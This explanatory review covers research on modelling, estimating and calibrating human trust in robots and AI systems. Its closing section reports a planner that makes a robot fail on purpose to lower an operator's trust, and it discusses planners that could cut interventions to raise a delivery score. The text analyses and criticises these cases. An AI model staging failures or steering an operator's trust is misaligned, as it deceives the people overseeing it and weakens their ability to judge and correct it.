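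Measures of reported trust and of behaviour sometimes disagree. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise people's reported trust, but their behaviour did not match. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to calibrate behaviour, which they can observe, rather than trust itself. Mehrotra and colleagues caution that people can rely on a system for reasons other than trust, and that questionnaires capture their beliefs better. Behaviour is the better target for safety, because a supervisor's opinion of a vehicle can prevent a collision only if it changes what the supervisor does. Questionnaires can still help explain that behaviour.

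Laboratory results may not carry over to real work, where people have more to lose. Of the user studies in the review, 78% included some risk, but this was usually the loss of points or a bonus. Only one used a physically risky task, taking apart vehicle batteries.

### Estimating trust from successes and failures

Repeatedly asking people how much they trust a system interrupts their work, so researchers have built models that estimate trust from events the system can log. Guo and Yang represent a person's trust by a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. Each success adds wₛ to α, each failure adds w_f to β, and the predicted trust is the mean, α/(α + β). The weights wₛ and w_f differ from person to person, and for most people a failure counts more than a success.

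Suppose the supervisor starts at Beta(1, 1) and adds 1 for each success but 2.5 for each failure. After 18 successes and two failures, their distribution is Beta(19, 6) and their trust is 0.76, compared with 0.86 if they had weighted successes and failures equally. For their trust to be 0.60, they would have to weight each failure almost six times as heavily as a success.

More experience does not correct this. If the vehicle's reliability is r, trust in the model eventually settles at:

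r × wₛ ÷ [r × wₛ + (1 − r) × w_f]

In Guo and Yang's model, with a reliability of 0.90 and weights of 1 for each success and 2.5 for each failure, trust settles at 0.78, which is too low for a system that reliable. They designed the model so that trust would settle because earlier experiments showed that people's trust does.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones' threat warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and people reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict each person's trust, the model used data from the other 38 people and that person's own early reports. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, significantly lower than that of earlier methods. Guo and Yang also found that people responded in three ways, and they called the groups Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers.

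The Beta model leaves out one effect of timing. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Desai and colleagues in which early failures led to much lower trust than later ones. In the model, an early failure causes a larger immediate drop because there is little other evidence. But final trust depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, so two failures at the start leave the same trust as two at the end.

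### Inferring trust from interventions

Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) also takes account of what the person does. It is a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of linked quantities that change over time, with a probability rule for each link. Trust is a hidden quantity in this network. It depends on earlier trust and on the robot's performance, and it affects whether the person intervenes. According to *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), OPTIMo uses four inputs:

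- whether the robot succeeded or failed
- whether the person intervened
- whether the person reported that their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same
- the person's rating of their trust, from 0 to 1

A simplified example shows how software can estimate trust from interventions. Suppose the software starts with equal probabilities of high and low trust, and that supervisors intervene on 10% of runs when their trust is high and 60% when it is low. After an intervention, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of high trust from 50% to 14%. After a run without an intervention, the probability rises from 50% to 69%. It would also rise if the supervisor wanted to intervene but was busy with another vehicle.

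Later models extend this approach. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) combines OPTIMo with an older model by Lee and Moray, so the trust estimate reflects the joint performance of the person and the robot. *TIP* (2023) covers teams of several people and robots, where someone may form an opinion of a robot from a colleague's experience. A night supervisor who has never used the vehicle could start with the day supervisor's level of trust in it, but would also inherit any mistakes in that judgment.

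### Different people, different responses

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that lets trust respond differently to good and poor performance. In its experiment, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They could widen the robots' formation to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. While also doing subtraction problems, they reported rises and falls in their trust in steps of five percentage points.

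The model is event-triggered, meaning the robots or the supervisor send an update only when something changes by more than a set amount. This reduces the number of messages, although in the experiment the simulation still paused if someone had not reported their trust for 45 seconds.

Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on their second. They sorted people into three groups. In the largest, which they call ambivalent (59.2%), trust rose and fell at similar speeds. The pessimistic group (32.6%) lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, and the optimistic group (8.2%) did the reverse. These percentages fit a total of 49 people better than 51 and imply only four people were optimists.

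A single model for everyone had a larger maximum error than models fitted to individuals. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had smaller maximum errors still, perhaps because the individual models picked up quirks of the first session that did not recur in the second. But if each group's maximum error covers only its own members, small groups also have an advantage, because the largest error among four people will usually be smaller than the largest among 51.

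Oddly, the coefficient for performance in the pessimistic group's model is negative, so better recent performance slightly lowers the predicted trust. These people may have been reacting to something other than the rate at which the robots found survivors.

### Planning around the operator's trust

A robot can use an estimate of a person's trust to choose its actions. Chen and colleagues built a planner like the one that could choose between crossing and taking a radar reading at the warehouse, but added the person's trust to the hidden state. The robot keeps a belief state over that trust and considers how each action might change it.

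The test task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. A person could let the robot pick up each object or step in and pick it up themselves.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores determine how confident a person needs to be in the robot. Letting it try the glass is worthwhile only if 3p − 9(1 − p) is above zero, where p is its chance of success, so p must be above 75%. For the can, p must be above 67%, and the bottles are worth trying at any chance above zero. Someone who puts the robot's success rate at 70% should therefore let it take the can but not the glass.

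To learn how people respond, the researchers collected usable data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. The planner built from these data moved the bottles first to build trust and left the glass until later. A simpler planner that ignored trust began with the glass because it had the highest score, so people with little trust stepped in. In tests with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, the planner that modelled trust significantly reduced how often people intervened. The robot always succeeded in these tests, so fewer interventions meant better results.

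*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies a similar model to a supervisor who can take over from a robot. The model's estimate of trust also depends on the type of incident the robot encountered, so the warehouse could treat a success in dust differently from one in clear air.

### A logic of trust

In *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) define trust in a formal logic, so that a program can check statements about it in the way a model checker tests a safety claim. They use a theory by Falcone and Castelfranchi that distinguishes the belief that another party is able to do a task (competence trust) from the belief that it is willing to (disposition trust). For a machine, being willing can mean that it will choose a suitable plan.

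At the crossing, the vehicle could look for a box with its camera alone or with its camera and radar. Suppose the supervisor thinks dust and clear air are equally likely.

- Competence trust uses the best plan available, which is to use both sensors. If their errors are independent, at least one sensor finds the box 97% of the time in dust and 99.8% in clear air, so competence trust is about 98%.
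- Disposition trust uses the worst plan that the vehicle might choose, which is to use the camera alone. This finds 70% of boxes in dust and 98% in clear air, so disposition trust is 84%.

The supervisor can therefore be confident that the vehicle is able to find a box without being confident that it will. A better camera would narrow this gap, and requiring the vehicle to always use its radar as well would close it.

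The logic can also express over-trust. If the warehouse has measured the vehicle's reliability as 0.86, a program can check whether the supervisor's modelled trust exceeds that figure.

In general, though, the checking problem is undecidable, so no program can answer every such question for every system. Huang and Kwiatkowska identify restricted versions that a program can solve, for example by limiting the number of future steps. One version can be solved efficiently, but it covers only trust that amounts to certainty, so it could not check a threshold of 0.86. The method also needs a model of how the person's beliefs and preferences lead to decisions, and Huang and Kwiatkowska do not explain how to obtain one. They also do not test the logic on real people.

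### CRiDiT

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the gap between users' trust in it and its trustworthiness during use. One score estimates its trustworthiness using a variant of Dempster-Shafer theory that shares conflicting mass among the claims in conflict instead of discarding it. A second score estimates the user's trust using subjective logic, based mainly on whether they accept each answer and partly on their ratings. The researchers chose not to use measures such as heart rate, which reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

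CRiDiT subtracts the first score from the second. A gap above a set threshold counts as over-trust, and a gap below the negative of that threshold counts as under-trust. The threshold was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. With any of these thresholds, the supervisor's gap of −0.26 would count as under-trust, and CRiDiT would display a message that the system generally performs well and that the supervisor can rely on it.

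Fifteen people used the chatbot for a total of 144 steps. Without telling them, observers inserted mistakes and corrections, and judged how much each should change the chatbot's score. The test exposed several problems:

- Every session began in under-trust. The chatbot's score started at 0.925, its language model's result on a general knowledge test, while people's scores started at 0.66 on average. The gap reflected the choice of starting score and not how well the chatbot did the task.
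- A gap could appear before anyone had misjudged anything. In one session, an inserted mistake cut the chatbot's score from 0.73 to 0.49 before the participant had seen the faulty answer. CRiDiT recorded over-trust of 0.38, most of which disappeared once the person had rated the answer.
- The threshold was strictest for legal tasks, but these had the fewest alarms, because the gaps there were smaller. Across all tasks, the gap exceeded the threshold on 103 of the 144 steps.

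When people over-trusted the chatbot, correcting its answer narrowed the gap between their trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases, while adding an explanation did so in only one of four. But observers counted each correction as evidence in the chatbot's favour, which automatically raised its score. People's trust also rose in three of the six cases.

The clearest findings are that people's trust scores stayed the same after 16 of 25 inserted faults, and that a general warning to check the output, shown without any other help, left the scores unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps. Ding and colleagues make no causal claims, because the observers chose when to intervene. The tests show that software can track two scores and act on the difference, but not that the scores are accurate or that acting on them improves anyone's judgement.

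### How people react to different kinds of uncertainty

People react differently to different kinds of uncertainty. Researchers have observed some of these reactions in people using machines, but have only extrapolated others from studies of judgement in general.

| Reaction | Where researchers found it | Status for autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer vague sources that agree to precise ones that conflict | Messages and forecasts, including those from experts and computer models | Extrapolated to sensors and robots |
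| People barely distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million, but react strongly to the difference between a tiny risk and none | General studies of risk | Extrapolated |
| People dislike not knowing all the possible outcomes | At least one study of decisions | Extrapolated |
| Unexplained errors cost more trust than explained ones | Automated systems | Found with machines |
| Trust falls faster after a machine's error than after a person's | Comparisons of machines and people | Found with machines |

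Suppose the camera reports "clear" in dust and the radar reports a box. The vehicle could display both reports or only the combined result, a 13% chance of a box. If the research on forecasts applies here, supervisors would trust the vehicle more with only the combined figure displayed. But the conflict could be the first sign of a faulty sensor, and hiding it would make that fault harder to notice.

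Small risks may be easier to understand as waiting times. If a fleet has 20 vehicles and each makes 50 approaches per shift, the fleet makes 1,000 approaches per shift. A collision risk of one in 10,000 per approach then means a collision about every ten shifts, while a risk of one in a million means one about every 1,000 shifts.

How a display groups outcomes may also matter. People tend to estimate probabilities by dividing them equally among the outcomes they have in mind and then adjusting. A display with two categories, "safe" and "collision", might therefore lead them to start at 50% for a collision. Splitting "safe" into "crossed", "stopped for a box" and "stopped needlessly" might lead them to start at 25%, although the vehicle's record is the same. This prediction is also extrapolated from judgement research.

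### Showing people the system's uncertainty

Experiments on displaying uncertainty have had mixed results. In a study by Wang and colleagues of an aid for identifying friend and foe in combat, people who knew the aid's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who did not. Earlier, in 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on whether they took its advice.

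Mehrotra and colleagues describe later experiments with a similar split. Zhang and colleagues found that showing an AI system's confidence helped people decide when to trust it, but Bansal and colleagues found that doing so did not necessarily lead to better decisions. One possible reason is that people may do no better than the machine on the difficult cases. If the vehicle reports low confidence in dust, a supervisor looking at the same dusty image may not see the box either.

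In other studies, messages about the driving situation reduced the time drivers spent trusting an automated car too much or too little by about 40%. An AI agent that said it did not know the answer and handed control back helped people adjust their trust quickly. Researchers also used smells in a driving simulator, with lemon signalling a fall in reliability and lavender a rise, and reported that these helped too.

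The confidence a system displays must also be accurate. In dust, a camera at the crossing that reports "box" with 90% confidence is right only 42% of the time, so showing the score would encourage people to trust the camera too much. Better trust ratings do not guarantee a quicker response. A driver may understand that a car is unreliable in fog and still take over too late to avoid a crash.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

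Researchers test many methods for improving trust mainly by measuring whether trust goes up. Suppose an explanation raises the supervisor's trust from 0.60 to 0.80. This helps if the vehicle's reliability is 0.86, but if its reliability is 0.50, the explanation turns slight over-trust into serious over-trust. To find out whether a method calibrates trust, researchers have to test it on systems of different reliability and check that trust rises for the reliable ones and falls for the unreliable ones. Mehrotra and colleagues cite the same argument from Miller.

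Explanations can easily fail to match people's reliance to a system's reliability. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted even a good system if nobody explained its errors, but that explanations could maintain or increase trust even when a system performed poorly. CRiDiT's message for under-trust has the same weakness because it encourages people to rely on the chatbot whenever CRiDiT records under-trust, including at the start, when the gap came from a general knowledge test.

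Calibrating people's trust can mean raising it. In *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), a planner that helped people and robots learn each other's intentions and capabilities improved team performance and trust. This result is expected when people start out underestimating a capable robot.

### Whether a system could manipulate its operator

Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that was likely to drop the wine glass. If the person trusted it too much, their planner sometimes made the robot fail on purpose with a bottle, so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. This is sensible because dropping a bottle it could have moved lowers the score by only 1 point, while letting it try to move the glass has an expected score of −7.8 if it would drop the glass 90% of the time.

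The argument for this behaviour is that it protects the person from a serious mistake, and that the robot arm could not speak. The person also ends up with a more accurate belief about the glass, but they reach it through false evidence, because the robot could have moved the bottle. The model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, which would no longer hold once they learned that some of its failures were staged. Deception also tends to damage trust more permanently than poor performance does.

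Building trust with easy tasks can mislead people too, even if every success is genuine. A warehouse planner could give a new supervisor several runs in clear air before the first run in dust. The supervisor would then intervene less in dust, although the earlier runs showed almost nothing about how the vehicle performs there. If the planner misclassified dusty air as clear, it would be making the supervisor less watchful just when they needed to catch its error.

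Whether a planner matches people's trust to a robot's reliability depends largely on the goal its designers give it. Chen and colleagues penalised a broken glass heavily, so their planner could score better by lowering trust when the robot was unreliable. A planner rewarded only for the number of deliveries could score better by reducing interventions, whether or not they were justified, even without an explicit goal of deceiving people.

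Ignoring trust also causes problems, since people in the same research stopped a robot that could have moved the glass safely. A reasonable test of a method for adjusting reliance is whether it would still work if the operator knew about it. Operators would probably discount a failure they knew was staged, but they would still learn from an announced demonstration. For example, the warehouse could place a box at the crossing on a dusty day and let new supervisors watch how often the camera misses it.
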